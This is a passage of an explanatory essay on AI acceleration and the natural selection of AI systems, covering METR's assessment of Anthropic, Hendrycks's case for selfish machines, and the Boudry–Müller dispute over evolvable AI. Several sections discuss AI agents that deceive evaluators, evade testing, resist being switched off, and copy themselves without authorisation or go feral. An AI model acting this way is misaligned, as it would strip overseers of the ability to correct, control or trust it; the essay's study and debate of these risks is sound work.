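Anthropic adopted a trial version of this with a 14-day wait, which Amodei said could grow, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). The company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

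How much the waiting period would slow research depends on how often new models appear. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* At that rate, a 14-day wait would keep each model out of research for roughly a third of the time until the next one is ready. A wait of 60 to 90 days would keep researchers about two models behind.

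Meanwhile, Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing advanced models, and Anthropic's latest came out in November, the Bulgarian site Actualno reported in *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of partisan commentary, counts four new Gemini models from Google since mid-October.

Some critics thought Amodei's proposal too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. Others thought the proposal dangerous, including Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company. Freedom Bunker quotes Le Pogam's objections that Amodei had not explained who would control the officials with power over AI, and that the rules would protect companies rich enough to afford lawyers. Federal legislation had largely stalled,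 but Stanton expected that to change once the Democrats took control of Congress in January (*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026).

By the start of December 2026, leading developers had delayed some of their own work by weeks, but no US federal law required them to. This fits Sutton's premise that humanity lacks a common authority. It does not show that people are unable to slow down, since the obstacles were a president's decision, a foreign government's suspicion and an inactive Congress, all of which can change.

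### Room above the human brain

Sutton's argument doesn't depend on his claim that researchers will work out how intelligence functions. Natural selection produced brains without anyone understanding intelligence, and developers train language models without knowing in detail how the finished models work. Developers might also build superintelligence without first working out how intelligence functions.

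Sutton himself thinks language models are the wrong route. He told Patel that they learn to imitate what people say, whereas an intelligent agent has a goal, acts, and learns from the consequences. Patel objected that models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is closer to computation, and that a system can learn about the physical world only by experience. If he is right, progress may stall until somebody finds a better method, but this would rule out superintelligence only if no such method existed.

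There are strong physical reasons to think machines could exceed human intelligence. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while an ordinary processor completes billions of cycles in that time. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second, and optical cables carry them more than a million times faster. A brain has to fit inside a skull, but a data centre can cover several football pitches. A human expert takes decades to train, whereas an engineer can copy a trained program in minutes.

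Energy limits also leave plenty of room for intelligence beyond the human level. Physics sets a minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which at that minimum would be enough for roughly 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. De Garis put the brain's processing rate at 10¹⁶ bits per second, so a perfectly efficient machine could do some 700,000 times as much on the same power. Nobody knows how to build such a machine, estimates of the brain's rate differ enormously, and doing more operations doesn't guarantee better thinking. Still, it would be a strange coincidence if human intelligence were the highest possible, since evolution was limited to brains that could fit through a birth canal and run on foraged food.

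METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how fast they are improving by giving them tasks, mostly in software, and recording how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, says METR originally estimated that this horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. For models released in 2024 and 2025, the doubling time is about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The tasks have clear right answers, so a long time horizon does not show that a model could run a company or raise a child.

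### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

If AI can do AI research, each generation can help build the next one sooner. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. In its full form, a model would design and train its successor without human involvement, which no existing system can do. AI that speeds up human researchers would be a partial form.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd considered several explanations for why Anthropic's models seemed to improve unusually fast in early 2026. One fast-improving model might mean little, especially since Anthropic had been behind on the index that measured this and may just have caught up. The company might have used much more computing power than usual, which it could not keep up. Models might have learned general skills that help on many tests at once. Or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers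 far more productive, though Todd doubted this.

Anthropic's own estimates of the speed-up then rose. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic estimated it at 1.5 times or more in September, in the system card (the technical report published with a model) for Claude Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7 times in the later card for Haiku 5.5.

In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, though Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

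The most thorough outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, including results for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main result. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on an index that combines many benchmarks 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

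METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which counts against one of Todd's explanations. It guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but called this very uncertain. People still ran the research and used AI mainly as an assistant.

The figure of 1.9 depends on how the data are analysed. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure for all developers together was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked slower than it was, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. It also notes that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look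 faster.

Employees gave much higher figures in informal polls, where users of the newest internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought, and because a programmer who finishes her own part in an hour may still have to wait a week for a training run. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

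Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. He also agreed that AI was speeding up the research, though he found it hard to say by how much. A moderate speed-up at one company is therefore likely, but there is much less reason to be confident that it will keep growing until people are no longer needed.

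Holding new capabilities back from the public, as Musk suggests, would not alone stop the feedback loop, because the models behind Anthropic's acceleration were unreleased. This explains why Amodei wants the law to cover internal use.

### Objections to runaway growth

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his site The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly disputes five assumptions behind the fear of an AI takeover: that AI is already getting smarter exponentially, that it will become a general-purpose intelligence like ours, that silicon can reproduce human intelligence, that intelligence can grow without limit, and that a superintelligence could solve most of our problems.

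When Kelly wrote the essay in 2017, he could find no evidence that AI was improving exponentially. He said that only the resources people put into AI were growing exponentially, while performance rose step by step. Performance has since grown exponentially on one measure, METR's time horizons. But investment has also grown exponentially, so Kelly can still ask what would happen to performance if investment stopped growing.

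He argues against general intelligence by comparing people with animals. A squirrel remembers where it put thousands of acorns, which no person could do, so he thinks it makes little sense to rank minds on a single scale. He adds that engineers always face trade-offs, and that a machine that does everything will lose to specialised machines at each task. But Bostrom's definition of superintelligence only requires better results than people get in nearly every field, which doesn't depend on a single scale. Such a machine could lose to a chess program at chess and still beat every human player.

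Kelly accepts that any computer can carry out any computation, but only if it has unlimited time and memory. In practice, he argues, a mind that thinks much as we do would need something like living brain tissue, and silicon machines will think in alien ways. This is an argument against human-like machines more than against superhuman ones. If he is right, the claim that a human-like superintelligence would eradicate humanity is weaker.

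He also argues that although intelligence surely has some limit, the physical comparison with the brain makes it unlikely that humans have reached it.

Kelly uses the term "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone produces progress. A physicist a thousand times smarter would still need a particle collider, and a cell takes just as long to divide no matter how fast a biologist thinks. This is a good reason to doubt sudden cures for every disease. It applies less to AI research, where many experiments run on computers, although large training runs still take months. Kelly ends by admitting that he could be wrong and that the chance of a superhuman AI is greater than zero.

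In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the hypothesis that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. One of his objections is that good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

When AI does the research that improves AI, whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last. Suppose that each doubling of AI's ability also doubles the amount of research that AI does, and that the first doubling takes a year. If every doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. The intervals shrink so quickly that, in theory, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If every doubling needs three times as much research, the second takes 18 months and the third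 27, so progress slows down even though AI is doing more research.

Thorstad cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that keeping up the usual rate of improvement in computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But chips went through about 20 doublings in that time, so each doubling needed only about 15 per cent more research than the last, which by itself would favour runaway growth.

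Thorstad answers that doubling the hardware does not double intelligence. Chess programs, for example, have gained roughly the same number of rating points each time their computing power doubled, so exponential growth in hardware produces only steady growth in skill. He also points to bottlenecks: if AI did nine-tenths of a research project instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would go only ten times faster, however clever the AI became. Infobae reports that METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck at Anthropic over the following 12 months, but also that METR had changed its mind about this several times and had no confidence in the conclusion.

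These objections give more reason to think that progress might be gradual than that it will stop below the human level. Sutton's argument requires only that superintelligence arrive eventually, and slow progress could still lead to it. But slow progress weakens his argument indirectly, because it gives governments more time to agree on limits.

### What the step about power adds

The last step in Sutton's argument is that power will move to whoever is most intelligent. With this step, he predicts that superintelligent machines will take over from people, as well as that people will build them. Without it, his argument would leave open who controls such a machine. A company might own it and a government regulate it, as they do with power stations.

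He gives little support for this claim. Scientists do not usually rule countries, and voters, armies and inherited wealth often matter more than intelligence. Humans do dominate the other animals, but chimpanzees did not design us or decide what we would want.

### How "inevitable" comes to depend on coordination

Sutton's argument holds only if people keep failing to coordinate, and he opposes some of the ways they might succeed. BetaKit reports that, at a conference in Edmonton, he likened calls to pause AI, limit its computing power or align it with people's goals to the centralised control of human beings, and said that fear drives both. He prefers "decentralized cooperation", in which agents with different goals work together for mutual benefit. That may be a reasonable political position, but he can't argue against shared limits and also treat their absence as a fact of nature.

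Amodei makes a similar claim when he calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also says that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely, so stopping is feasible for at least his own company.

Game theory shows why such beliefs matter. Suppose two developers can each race or go slowly. Each gets 4 if both go slowly, because the technology is then safest, and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. If a developer thinks its rival will go slowly with probability p, the developer's average payoff is 4p for going slowly and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, for racing. Going slowly is better only if p is more than two-thirds.

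Both developers would rather go slowly together, but each will race if convinced that the other will. A chief executive who believes that superintelligence is inevitable has a low p, so she races, and her rival sees this and races too. Her belief thus helps to bring superintelligence about. Outside evaluators can raise p by letting the developers check on each other. A law can also discourage racing, and a penalty of 1 for anyone who races would lower the threshold from two-thirds to one-third.

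If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, each developer would do better to race whatever it expected the other to do. Reassurance would be useless, and only a large enough penalty could slow them down. A developer may see its situation this way if it expects to control the world by winning, but it should not if it expects to lose control of what it builds, because winning would then be worth very little.

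## How natural selection could act on AI systems

Competition between developers affects what kind of AI they build as well as how fast they build it. If companies and armies copy the systems that help them win and drop the rest, AI may evolve by natural selection even if nobody intends it to. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, gave the best-known version of this argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He asks which traits would spread among AI systems once people have built them, and concludes that selfishness would be one. His argument does not depend on animal evolution tending toward intelligence.

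### Hendrycks's case for selfish machines

Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection and will continue to do so. Developers make many different systems, and newer systems keep features of older ones. Some designs spread further than others because they work better, as when a company with a weak design copies a rival's stronger one.

Natural selection could act on AI systems through competition among the organizations that use them. In Hendrycks's hypothetical story, companies start by giving AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) routine work such as writing emails, and staff check the results carefully. After months or years without a mistake, staff stop checking to save time. A firm that used to describe each advertisement in detail now asks its agent for a new campaign. Later it gives the agent a bank account and the power to hire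 and fire people, so that it can carry out its own plans. Companies that refuse fall behind. Hendrycks expects governments and armed forces to hand over decisions for the same reason.

Hendrycks imagines one company that tells its agent never to break the law and another that tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can sometimes also profit from a crime. He concludes that agents with weaker constraints will generally outperform the others, so more companies will adopt them. He expects the same of agents that deceive people, seek power or resist being switched off. By "selfish" he means that an agent pursues its own interests with little regard for humans. In his argument, nobody has to design agents to be selfish, and one careful developer can't prevent it, because less considerate agents would outcompete the considerate one.

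AI systems could also evolve quickly. Hendrycks thinks systems that modify their own code could go through many generations in a few minutes, whereas a human generation takes decades.

Hendrycks does not claim to know how future AI will work. But he points out that people predicted eclipses before they understood gravity, and that biologists worked out natural selection before anyone knew about DNA. He also doesn't think the outcome is certain, and he recommends designing agents' motives carefully, limiting what they can do and building institutions that encourage cooperation.

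His example about the law leaves out what happens when somebody catches the agent. Its owner may be fined, lose customers and replace it with a more honest one. Having more options makes an agent fitter only if using them helps it on average, and that depends on how well people watch it.

### How fast a trait spreads

In the early 1970s, the American scientist George Price published an equation for how the average amount of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

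change in average z = Cov(f, z) / f̄ + E(z′ − z)

Here z is how much of the trait a member of the population has, f is its fitness, f̄ is the average fitness, and z′ is the average amount of the trait among its offspring. The first term is the effect of selection. The covariance is positive when members with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second term is the average difference in the trait between offspring and their parents, weighted by each parent's number of offspring.

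In a hypothetical industry, 10 per cent of AI agents cut corners and the rest follow the rules. Companies periodically choose which agents to keep and copy. Each corner-cutter leaves 1.2 copies on average, and each rule-follower leaves 1.0. Let z be 1 for a corner-cutter and 0 for a rule-follower, so that the average of z is the corner-cutters' share. Average fitness is 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.02. The covariance between fitness and z is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018, and dividing it by average fitness gives 0.0176. If copies are exact, the second term of the Price equation is zero, so the corner-cutters' share rises from 10 per cent to about 11.8 per cent.

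At first there is one corner-cutter for every nine rule-followers, and this ratio grows by a factor of 1.2 each generation. Corner-cutters become the majority in the thirteenth generation, when they make up 54.3 per cent of the population. This would take thirteen months if companies chose their agents once a month, or thirteen hours if software chose them every hour.

Now suppose testers examine the agents and delete a quarter of the corner-cutters' copies. The corner-cutters' fitness drops from 1.2 to 0.9. Average fitness is then 0.99 and the covariance is −0.009. The corner-cutters' share falls to 9.1 per cent after one generation and below 1 per cent after 23. The agents still vary and pass on their traits, but selection now works against cutting corners.

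The testers can miss most of the corner-cutters and still reduce their share of the population, because deleting more than one in six of their copies pushes their fitness below 1.0. Starting early helps, since testers who wait until the thirteenth generation need another 23 generations to bring the share back under 10 per cent.

Testing can also favour agents that hide what they do. If some agents cut corners so discreetly that testers delete only one copy in ten, those agents have a fitness of 1.08 and spread despite the tests.

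Developers can also change what the next generation inherits, which is the second term of the equation. If they delete no systems but retrain 15 per cent of the new corner-cutters to follow the rules, selection raises the share of corner-cutters from 10 to 11.8 per cent and retraining brings it back to 10. The second term mostly reflects random mutation in animals, but in AI it can be large and deliberate, which makes the outcome harder to predict from selection alone.

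### Whether AI is more like a dog than a wolf

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but object that dogs meet them too. For many generations, people have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and many breeds are now meek and obedient. Natural selection in Lewontin's sense can therefore produce the opposite of selfishness. According to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks uses this broad sense to show that AI will evolve, but his prediction that it will become selfish holds only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses the winners. They agree with Hendrycks that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance in biology, but think it determines what kind of AI we should expect.

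The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith compares kinds of evolution by placing populations in a "Darwinian space", where each dimension measures how closely a population resembles a textbook case of natural selection in one respect. One dimension is how faithfully parents pass on their traits. Another is how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. A third is how smooth the fitness landscape is, meaning whether small changes in design usually make small changes in success. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because they copy themselves but do not mutate. Empires are another because they compete and grow but have no clear offspring.

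Boudry and Friederich give several reasons to think AI development differs from textbook cases of natural selection. Animals inherit their traits almost entirely from their parents, but an AI company can take an idea from a rival whose models are unrelated to its own. Engineers can also throw out a design and start again, while animals mostly change in small steps. Most importantly, engineers have some idea of what a change will do before they make it, and they decide which results to keep.

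The borrowing of ideas is the least reassuring of these differences. Bacteria also pass genes to bacteria that are not their offspring, which is one reason antibiotic resistance spreads so fast. A harmful but profitable trait could spread between AI companies in the same way.

Foresight and control matter more. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, because most choose their own mates. AI systems are domesticated because people decide which ones to build, release and retire. GPT-5, for example, did not arise from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild. The description still fits the leading companies fairly well, since METR found that people run the research even at Anthropic.

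A domesticated AI system can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and Boudry and Friederich note that an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Domestication protects the public only if breeders want what the public wants, or if someone makes them act as though they do. Much of Hendrycks's argument therefore still holds, because the breeder in his example about the law is a company that may be happy with an agent that breaks the law undetected.

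Boudry and Friederich accept that markets can produce results that no company intended. They compare AI with other risky technologies, aviation and nuclear energy, and argue that fierce competition need not select for dangerous traits the way blind evolution does. Aviation is the more encouraging comparison, because an airline whose planes crash soon loses its passengers, so competition rewards safety. But a crash is hard to miss, whereas an AI agent that secretly cheats a competitor or a tax office harms people who are not its owner's customers and may never find out.

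#### Hiding from the breeder

An intelligent AI system might work out which traits its developers are selecting for and fake them. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish system that understood its situation would try to evade domestication, but this assumes the system is already selfish without explaining how it became so. For deception to build up by natural selection, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without the developers ever reacting effectively. Boudry and Friederich know of no convincing reason to expect this.

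Selection can make a population better at fooling the people who inspect it, even without any selfish motive to begin with. Rice growers, for example, have pulled up weeds by hand for centuries. They tend to miss the plants that resemble their crop, so some forms of barnyard grass have evolved to look very much like young rice. AI developers, however, have better tools than rice farmers and can change their inspections much faster than a grass can evolve.

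#### Going feral

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case, in which AI systems copy themselves without human supervision and compete for money and computing time. Such systems would have "gone feral", like farm animals that escape and breed in the wild. If they also varied, blind selection could favour those best at surviving and acquiring resources. Boudry and Friederich call this a grave danger to human societies if the systems are superintelligent. They add that intelligent systems might plan their own evolution, so that it would not be blind even outside human control. Such a plan could still be bad for humans.

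### The 2026 dispute over evolvable AI

In a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), Eörs Szathmáry, Viktor Müller and Luc Steels argued that this danger may be close. Szathmáry is a theoretical biologist who wrote the standard book on major evolutionary transitions with John Maynard Smith. Müller studies the evolution of viruses, and Steels founded an AI laboratory in Brussels. In their abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they define evolvable AI as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They also distinguish breeder scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which they do not.

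The authors think evolvable AI could be dangerous well before it reaches human-level intelligence. Viruses have no intelligence, yet after centuries of effort people have eradicated only one infectious human disease, smallpox, as Boudry points out in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026). Attempts to destroy a reproducing population leave behind the members that are hardest to destroy, and these produce the next generation.

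A simple calculation shows how this could go wrong with software. Suppose that 100 copies of a program are loose on the internet and each makes two new copies before it stops running, but defenders delete 60 per cent of the new copies before they can replicate. Each copy then leaves 0.8 successors on average, so the population would eventually die out. Now suppose that one of the 100 is a variant that is harder to find, and defenders delete only 40 per cent of its copies. It leaves 1.2 successors on average. By the twelfth generation the total has fallen to about 16, and the defenders seem to be winning. By the twenty-sixth it is above 100 again, and almost every copy is the harder-to-find variant. In practice, a single variant might die out by chance, and defenders could improve their methods.

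Evolvable AI could also adapt faster than viruses. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, where Szathmáry works, explains that such systems could pass on what they had learned and improve themselves by design instead of waiting for useful mutations. The authors want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under complete, centralised human control. Otherwise, Szathmáry warns, evolvable AI may replace or at least dominate humans in a new major transition. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight earlier transitions in nearly four billion years. AI replacing or dominating humans would be a form of the necessity claim's "next step", but the authors say regulation can prevent it.

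Boudry agreed in a letter to PNAS that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but said that the authors had overstated how near it is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered with several arguments in *Reply to Boudry*, and Boudry responded to these on his website.

#### What breeders can see

Müller and colleagues think breeding could go wrong even under full human control. As AI systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by what they visibly do (their phenotype), because nobody will understand their inner workings. Tests of behaviour can easily miss rare disasters. If a model fails catastrophically once in a million uses, a developer who runs 10,000 tests has a 99 per cent chance of seeing no such failure. After release, 100 million uses would produce about 100.

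In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that this is probably true and carries some risk, but replies that dog breeders worked the same way for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a dog with a rare fault endangers only the few people who meet it, whereas a company may run the same faulty model in millions of conversations at once.

#### Whether a model has anything to gain from deceiving people

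Müller and colleagues also argue that deception would give AI systems leverage over people, whether it evolved or came from training. The systems could use this leverage to gain further abilities, including reproduction with heritable variation. As evidence that the danger is close, they cite reports that AI systems have already copied themselves, in some cases without authorisation. They say this copying makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible, though it is not yet a result of evolution.

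Boudry thinks that current models only appear to deceive. A moth whose wing pattern fools birds has no conscious intention to do so, but genes for the pattern become more common because it works. He says that a language model already in use has nothing comparable at stake, since deceiving people does not affect whether it is copied. He also argues that a program's "goals" are narrow and depend on the task, unlike the lasting drives of an animal that evolved to survive.

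His point about copies is only partly right. A single conversation usually doesn't affect how many copies of a model exist, but companies use people's ratings to train models and to choose between versions. If people rate a flattering or misleading answer higher than an honest one, the next version can become more likely to give such answers. Companies are then selecting among versions of a model during development, much as breeders select among puppies. This can make a model misleading without giving it any drive to survive.

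#### How much to do before the danger is certain

Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle. Under the version governments adopted at Rio in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Müller and colleagues argue that policy should address the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, since some experts think AI could cause society to collapse.

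Boudry objects that refusing a technology can also kill people. He blames the fear of nuclear power for tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. He accepts that a catastrophic and irreversible risk may justify stronger precautions, but says that judging whether AI poses one takes knowledge of biology and psychology as well as machine learning. Müller and colleagues know biology, so their worry is harder to dismiss as a computer scientist's naivety.

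The two sides are closer on policy than this suggests. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild. He is less pessimistic about what would happen if some escaped, arguing that parasites rarely kill off their host populations and viruses often become milder. This is true of many parasites that need living hosts, but a fungus that can infect many kinds of amphibian has helped to drive dozens of species extinct. Boudry also expects people would need obedient AI systems to hunt down the feral ones.

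#### Drawing a line that regulators can use

A ban on self-replicating agents requires a way to tell when a system has become one. In a second letter to PNAS, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems will be hard to enforce until someone turns it into measurements. They want regulators to ask whether a system "can become a lineage" as well as how capable it is.

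Assessors would examine five properties of a system. They would check whether it can start new copies of itself and whether its instructions, memories, tools or code persist from one copy to the next. They would also look for ways in which copies come to differ, for pressures that make some copies more successful, such as popularity with users, and for access to things like web browsers and cloud computers. The first four properties roughly cover Lewontin's conditions, and the last bears on whether the system could act outside its developer's control.

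It makes sense to look at the whole system because the software around a model can change while the model stays the same. Rana and Singh cite an agent that rewrites its own instructions, skills and memory while it runs. They want developers of powerful agents to keep records of descent that list the changes to each version and the models that went into it. They would also forbid agents from acquiring cloud computing on their own or releasing themselves without supervision.

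The letter calls for measurable thresholds, but the limits it proposes are bans and requirements, such as shutdown tests and independent logs of risky actions, without numerical values. One useful measurement would be the average number of lasting copies that each running copy starts without permission. If that number stays below one, an outbreak will eventually die out, as an epidemic does. Regulators would have to measure it separately for each variant because, as in the example of the 100 escaped programs, a low average can hide one variant that is spreading.

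### When AI systems design their own successors

Boudry and Friederich don't expect selection to become blinder if advanced AI takes over the design of its successors. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, works out some of what could happen in that case by modelling a population of programs that each propose successors. As in a breeder scenario, people do the selecting. They can't control what the programs propose, but they decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive, which is the program's fitness in the model.

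#### Why fitness can fall

Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which describes when average fitness rises, follows from the Price equation if we take fitness itself as the trait. When offspring are exact copies, the equation's second term is zero, and average fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the average. In the example of the corner-cutting agents, before any testing, the variance is 0.0036 and the average is 1.02, so the average rises by about 0.0035. Because variance is never negative, average fitness can't fall when there is no mutation.

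When mutation is frequent, a less fit type can outcompete a fitter one. Suppose one type of virus has a fitness of 1.5, but 40 per cent of its offspring carry a lethal mutation. Another has a fitness of only 1.1 but tolerates mutation better and loses 5 per cent. The first type leaves 0.9 surviving offspring and the second about 1.05, so the second wins. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", because on a chart of fitness the winning type sits on a broad, low hill and the losing type on a tall, narrow peak. Harris notes that experiments with viruses have confirmed the effect.

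An AI system could change far more in one generation than a virus does, and its successors might have little in common with it. Harris therefore replaces small, reversible mutations with an endlessly branching tree of possible programs, in which no lineage returns to an earlier design. In the simplest case, the tree does not branch because each program designs exactly one successor, and each successor is worse than its designer. There are no competing programs for selection to act on, so fitness can fall to zero.

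An intelligent program might design a worse one, though Harris agrees that this seems odd. Harris says a temporarily worse design could be a necessary step toward a much better one. A program could also be bad at judging its own designs.

A program's evolutionary success depends on how well its descendants do. Harris measures this with what he calls a lineage exponent, the average factor by which a program's line of descendants grows per generation over the long run. Suppose program A has a fitness of 1.3 but all its descendants have 0.9, while program B has a fitness of 1.0 and descendants with 1.1. After two generations, A's line is still slightly ahead, at 1.17 to 1.1. After three, B's line leads by 1.21 to 1.05, and A's share then shrinks toward zero. The lineage exponents are 0.9 for A and 1.1 for B. People who chose programs only by their current performance would have expected A to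 win.

#### What locking adds

Harris shows that fitness does reach its maximum under two further conditions. The first is that fitness is bounded, so there is a level no program can exceed. The second, which he calls locking, is that each program has at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and from then on produces only copies like itself.

Locked copies preserve a program's old design in case its new ones turn out badly. Suppose that the highest fitness any program can reach is 2 and that a tenth of all offspring are locked. The unlocked part of the population can then grow by a factor of at most 1.8 each generation, because a tenth of its offspring join the locked part. A locked line with a fitness of 2 doubles each generation, so its size relative to the unlocked part grows by a factor of almost 200 in fifty generations. Eventually,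 nearly every program is locked and has a fitness close to the maximum.

A weaker safeguard, which gives every program only some chance of designing a successor at least as fit as itself, does not achieve this, because average fitness can keep rising and falling forever. Locking is also less effective when fitness has no upper limit. New programs may then keep appearing that are successful enough to far outnumber all the older locked copies, and a large share of each new program's offspring may be failures.

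High fitness in AI systems is good for people only if people reward the right things. Rewarding the right things may still not be enough, because a single bad program might cause a catastrophe even if almost all the others were excellent.

#### Why both capability and deception spread

Harris then supposes that a program can gain computing power both by being useful and by fooling its evaluators. Its fitness is the sum of these two contributions, and a program can have any combination of them. If usefulness can contribute up to 1.0 and deception up to 0.3, the best honest program has a fitness of 1.0 and the best program overall has 1.3. With bounded fitness and locking, the population's fitness approaches 1.3, so the evaluators end up with programs whose usefulness and deception are both close to the maximum.

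Harris's model partly answers Boudry and Friederich's objection that theories of deception assume selfishness from the start. The programs in the model don't want anything. Some designs receive more computing power because evaluators overrate them, much as grass that looks like rice survives because farmers leave it in the field. But the model assumes that deception increases fitness. If evaluators caught deception often enough, it would reduce fitness and selection would remove it, just as testing removed the corner-cutting agents.

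The result also depends on capability and deception being independent. If deceiving people used computing power that a program needed for its work, the fittest programs might be honest. But a more capable program may also be better at deceiving people, in which case selection for capability would also favor deception.

Harris suggests giving programs computing power based on objective results, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, rather than human opinion. Programs might still learn to exploit flaws in the scoring, but they would gain nothing by misleading a person. This method would be hard to apply to much of the work people want from AI. A computer can check whether a program sorts a list correctly, but there is no such test for good medical advice or a fair summary of a dispute.

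He calls the model extremely simplified. Its programs do not communicate, form alliances, combine their code or adjust to what people do. It also assumes that humans always allocate the computing power. A program that could buy or steal its own computing power would no longer depend on any evaluator, so a better scoring system would not restrain it.

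## When selection would favour machines that help humans

How AI systems treat people may depend on how long they need us. Butler expected machines to treat us kindly because "their existence is as dependent upon ours as ours is upon the lower animals". The comparison is not very comforting, because people depend on hens for eggs, yet few of the more than 20 billion chickens alive today are treated kindly.

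Butler's argument also has a gap, because machines can depend on people without selection favouring the machines that help them. Suppose there are two families of AI systems, and one uses some of its resources to keep hospitals and power stations running. This keeps more people alive, and they repair broken AI systems of both families. The helpful family gives up resources for a benefit that its rival shares, so it falls behind even though both depend on people. Selection will favour helpfulness only if people treat the helpful family better than the other.

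### A model of machines that need repair

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, a draft paper from MIT, Lo and Zhao (2026) start from Butler's sentence and work out when selection would bear it out. Lo is a financial economist, and the paper's central idea resembles insurance, which can be worth a small cost in ordinary years if it pays out in a disaster.

The model follows lineages of AI systems, each a family of running copies that share a training recipe and a way of behaving. One generation is a cycle of training and deployment. A self-directed copy spends everything it earns on copying itself. An aligned copy gives up a fraction c of its earnings to provide a service to humans. Each lineage passes on its aligned share, the fraction of its copies that help humans.

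In each generation there is a probability p of a shock, such as a power failure or a fault in shared software, that hits every copy at once. Afterwards, copies survive only if they are restored. Humans try to restore the ones that have helped. They restore an aligned copy with probability s, their targeting accuracy, and a self-directed copy with probability 1 − s. If s is 1 they never make a mistake, and if it is 0.5 they are choosing blindly. A lineage may also be able to restore itself, perhaps from its own backups. The capacity ratio compares self-restoration with human help. At a ratio of 0.1, self-restoration gives each copy a tenth as many successors as a copy gets when humans restore it.

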